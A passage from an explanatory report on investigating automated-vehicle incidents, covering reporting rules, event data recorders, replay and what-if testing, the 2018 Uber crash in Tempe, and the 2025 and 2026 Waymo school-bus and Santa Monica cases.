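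| EU aviation occurrence rules | Events that could endanger an aircraft, even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours for staff to tell their employer, then 72 hours for the employer | The aviation authority |

The UN row is based on Consumer Reports' description of the January draft. The EU's existing approval rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authority.

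The rules differ most over events in which nobody gets hurt. If the shuttle brakes late on a public road and a nurse jumps out of the way, NHTSA's order requires no report, because the shuttle hit nothing. Under the UN rules, whether the event must be reported depends on what counts as an occurrence, and GlobalAutoRegs lists guidance on that question as unfinished. After a comparable near miss between two airliners, the European authority would receive a report within six days.

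Article 73 would not cover the shuttle, because most of the AI Act does not apply directly to motor vehicles. Where the article does apply, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule is useful for learned components, because an overnight update could otherwise replace the network that failed.

### Why counts need miles

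Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for either. If one operator reports 60 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 6 in 1 million, the first has ten times as many crashes but one-fifth of the crash rate.

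Counts also depend on how well a company can detect crashes involving its cars. A robotaxi operator receives data from its cars almost immediately, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. Changes to the reporting rules also affect counts. Since June 2025, a company has not had to report a crash in which another car runs into its robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage, provided nobody is hurt and the robotaxi hits nothing else. A fall in reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

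Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven, whether the vehicle was outside its operating limits, and whether a remote assistant was involved. NHTSA already asks about operating limits, but companies can claim the answer is confidential. They can also claim confidentiality for the software version and the written account of the crash, the parts another operator would most want to read.

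### Confidential near-miss schemes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has passed on such warnings since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the industry to urgent hazards, and put the reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration can impose penalties, but it generally waives them for people who report their own unintentional violations within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

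The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report and may do so mainly to protect their licences. It is valuable because it describes hazards that nobody had thought to count.

US robotaxi staff have no comparable national reporting scheme. Vehicle logs record some of what a pilot would report, but not whether a remote assistant misread a blurred image or felt pressure to answer quickly. An assistant who has given a wrong answer has as much reason to keep quiet as a pilot who has misread a chart. The hospital could start small by having another department collect reports from porters and remote assistants and remove the names.

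### What vehicle recorders keep

A conventional event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed, braking and seat-belt data when a car detects a crash. The European rule for these recorders, available on EUR-Lex, does not require manufacturers to add a sensor just to record something the car doesn't already measure. Investigators can learn a lot about what a human driver did from speed and braking data, but not whether an automated driving system detected the person in front of it.

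The new UN rules add images to the recorded data. A May 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, called for images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The responsible UN working party then adopted a revised version. The UN's recorder specialists had already agreed to make images mandatory.

Camera images don't show how the software interpreted the scene. If a shuttle's recording clearly shows a wheelchair user, the detector may have missed them, or it may have found them and the planning software may have predicted that they would stop. Investigators need the list of detected objects, the predicted paths and the planned actions to determine which happened. A short recording also leaves out earlier causes, such as a map update that morning. A recorder triggered only by a crash saves nothing when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

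Limited storage does not justify keeping so little data on the shuttle. A two-megapixel colour camera taking ten frames a second produces about 60 megabytes a second without compression, or 1.7 terabytes in an eight-hour shift, which fits on one ordinary drive. The operator could keep the images from every shift for a week, so that they are still available if a nurse reports on Thursday a near miss that happened on Monday.

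### Working through an incident

If the shuttle hits a wheelchair user at dusk beside a parked van, the first job is to preserve the evidence. Someone has to stop the vehicle from overwriting its logs, copy them, and save the exact software, network weights, map, calibration and settings that were on board. The messages between the shuttle and the control room should be kept with them. If the rest of the fleet needs an urgent update, the operator can install it after making those copies.

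The investigators then build a timeline, which requires matching the clocks. If the camera's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead of the brake controller's, the shuttle's apparent position is wrong by 1.1 metres, and braking that began after a detection can appear to have begun before it.

Next, they feed the recorded sensor data through the same software on the same type of computer. If the detector misses the person again, they can repeat the failure as often as they need to study it. If it now finds the person, the cause may lie outside the network, such as an overheated computer that dropped frames. A replay is incomplete if the shuttle stored only compressed images, because compression can change what the network detects.

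What-if tests change one thing at a time. If the detector still misses the person when investigators brighten the images, but finds them when the van is edited out, the van is a more likely cause than the dusk. Editing images can itself cause detection errors, so the team should repeat the test with a dummy, a real van and real dusk. Once a change makes the shuttle brake earlier, the recorded images no longer match its position, and the rest of the test has to run in simulation.

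A successful what-if test shows only that a change would have prevented this collision. Lowering the detection threshold might have saved this person but could also cause a standing passenger to fall on another trip, so the fix has to go through the same regression tests as any other update.

The collision is also evidence about the safety case. Both channels must have missed the wheelchair user, or detected them too late. If the fleet had run for 20,000 hours, a system that exactly met its target would have had only a 2 per cent chance of any collision by then. The team should therefore reopen the claim that the camera and lidar fail independently, even if it finds a convincing local cause.

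### Why one decision is hard to explain

Saliency maps can mislead investigators who want to know why a network missed a person. These maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's output, so if one highlights a van, the van may seem to explain the miss. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular methods produce much the same map when a network's trained numbers are replaced with random ones. Those maps reflect the image's edges more than anything the network has learned.

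Even an accurate map does not show what to fix, so it is more useful to find out which other people the network would miss. For example, the team can collect 200 images of wheelchair users beside vans and 200 of wheelchair users in the open, and compare the miss rates. If the detector misses 30 in the first group and none in the second, the team can test for that hazard, restrict the system's use and retrain the detector, even if it still cannot identify which numbers in the network caused the miss.

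### Tempe, March 2018

The first death of a pedestrian in a collision with an automated test car shows how these steps fit together. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report in November 2019. It reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs:

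| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | It reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
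| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the path and recognised an emergency, but held back its response |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At about 44 mph, the car needed 28 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed. It was still some 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and had to start predicting her path again. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

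Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision altogether. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² starting 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 17 mph instead of 39.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but Uber had disabled it while its system was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

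NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the issues the board examined beyond the component itself, including oversight of the safety driver, Uber's safety culture, and state and federal policy. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had cameras facing its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, and some months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. Its test division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Arizona had no process for checking whether a company was ready to test.

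The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Its recommendations included a full safety management system for Uber's test division and mandatory safety self-assessments that NHTSA would evaluate.

### Looking past the component with CAST

CAST (causal analysis based on system theory) is a method for finding such organisational causes. Nancy Leveson developed it from the same theory as STPA, which looks for hazards before an accident. The investigators state the loss and the hazard, then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that was supposed to control that hazard. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why the action seemed right at the time. They then look for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as poor communication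 or deadline pressure, and recommend changes to the whole control structure.

In Tempe, the software was responsible for avoiding obstacles and the operator for catching its mistakes. The operator's inattention was a failure of control, but the method requires the analysis to go further. Monitoring a machine that nearly always drives well is dull, and people are known to become complacent when they do it. Uber's managers relied on her attention, removed her colleague and did not check the video. The engineers' one-second delay made sense only if someone was watching the road, so it was dangerous in combination with the managers' decisions.

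A fair criticism of such methods is that they produce long lists of causes without showing which mattered most. The diagram also reflects the analyst's choices, and almost any decision can look like a missing control in hindsight. The method works best alongside the replay and what-if tests, which can show how much difference a particular change would have made.

### A safety board, a regulator and a court

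The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents. It can make recommendations to anyone, but it cannot order a recall or fine a company. Its investigators' factual findings can be used in lawsuits for damages, but US law keeps the board's conclusions out, which makes it easier for companies and witnesses to be frank.

NHTSA looks for safety defects and can force a recall. That power gets vehicles fixed sooner, but it gives the company a reason to disclose only what it must, and an investigation can end with a remedy but little explanation. A court decides who is guilty or must pay damages. In the Tempe case, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The criminal case therefore addressed none of the organisational failures that the board had found in 2019.

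The NTSB's "no-blame" approach has limits. A probable cause that begins with the operator's distraction reads very much like blame. The board also makes the companies involved parties to its investigations because they understand their systems best, so it depends on them for technical information. Recipients of its recommendations can also ignore them. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the board rated responses to several of its recommendations on automated vehicles as unacceptable, including NHTSA's response to the two from the Tempe investigation.

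Britain plans a specialised version of the no-blame model. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability, and they will have powers to enter premises and examine vehicles and data. The government has aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. One weakness is that the same minister also authorises the vehicles. An inspector who concludes that a vehicle should not have been approved will be criticising the department that appointed them, so inspectors will need firm control over what they investigate and publish.

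### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. The car passed close to children getting off, according to the NHTSA report quoted in School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, given how far the cars had driven.

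The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations using cameras on its buses. It asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, and Waymo refused, according to Koopman. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would stop, had a fix, and would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describes the affected software as the releases from 20 August 2025 until the 5 November release. A car running this software might slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo had finished updating the 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, so the recall recorded a fix already in place. Five days before the filing, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)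 reported that the district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. These incidents suggested that the fix was not enough. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

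Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. Until it received that reply, the car handled the situation better than they did. The software's tentative assessment was correct, and the human check removed the protection, which is the opposite of what people usually expect from a human in the loop.

The preliminary account does not explain why the assistant gave that answer. An investigator would want to know what the assistant could see, how sharp the video was, how long the assistant had to decide, and whether the four passing cars made the bus seem inactive. How often such errors happen also matters, but the total number of questions is not public. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey in which Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

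Even before those answers are known, the software could let an assistant prolong a stop for a possible school bus but not end it while the car's own sensors still detect flashing lights or a stop arm. Some cars would then wait too long behind a parked bus with faulty lights. Asking a second assistant would help less than it seems, because both would be looking at the same video.

### Did the fix work?

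On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix of 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and mentions six violations that Atlanta schools recorded.

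The fact that most of the incidents came after the update does not by itself show that the update had no effect. If there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before it and 22 in the 26 weeks after, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost half. That would still be a poor result for an update meant to keep the cars stationary.

According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Violations may still have occurred, since a citation requires a camera or a witness. But Austin alone had recorded more than one violation a week in autumn 2025, and if its bus cameras were still running, such a long gap is unlikely to be luck. The most likely explanation is that a later change worked where the recalled update had not. NHTSA's query should establish what that change was. One of Waymo's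 November recalls suggests that the underlying weakness may extend beyond school buses, since Rivers reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers at stopping for school buses depends almost entirely on the denominator. School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes in the US in a year, or about 12 per million miles driven. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week in 2025, so 25 known violations over 14 weeks would be 0.9 per million miles. But only Austin's buses are known to have recorded the cars systematically. If a twentieth of Waymo's miles were in Austin, the 19 violations there would come to almost 14 per million. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than people. A count of the stopped school buses the cars encountered would settle the matter.

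NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not have revealed any of this, because no car hit anyone. The evidence came from bus cameras, witnesses and repeated complaints from a school district.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

Eleven days after the Austin event, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how she got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. This event did require a report within five days, because the car struck a pedestrian.

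Waymo said that its car had slowed to below 6 mph at impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only reactions from the same starting speed, so it does not address whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph beside a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

The NTSB's investigations of both January events were still open on its list of 20 April 2026. The only completed investigations of automated driving on that list are Tempe and a 2017 collision in Las Vegas, where a lorry reversed slowly into a driverless shuttle that had stopped for it. The attendant on board could not reach the manual controller quickly enough to move the shuttle. Koopman expects the final report on the school buses in 2027 or early 2028, 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened. Waymo will have replaced the software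 many times by then, so the recommendations about remote assistance and about when a company should stop driving while it looks for a fix will probably stay useful longer than findings about the code.
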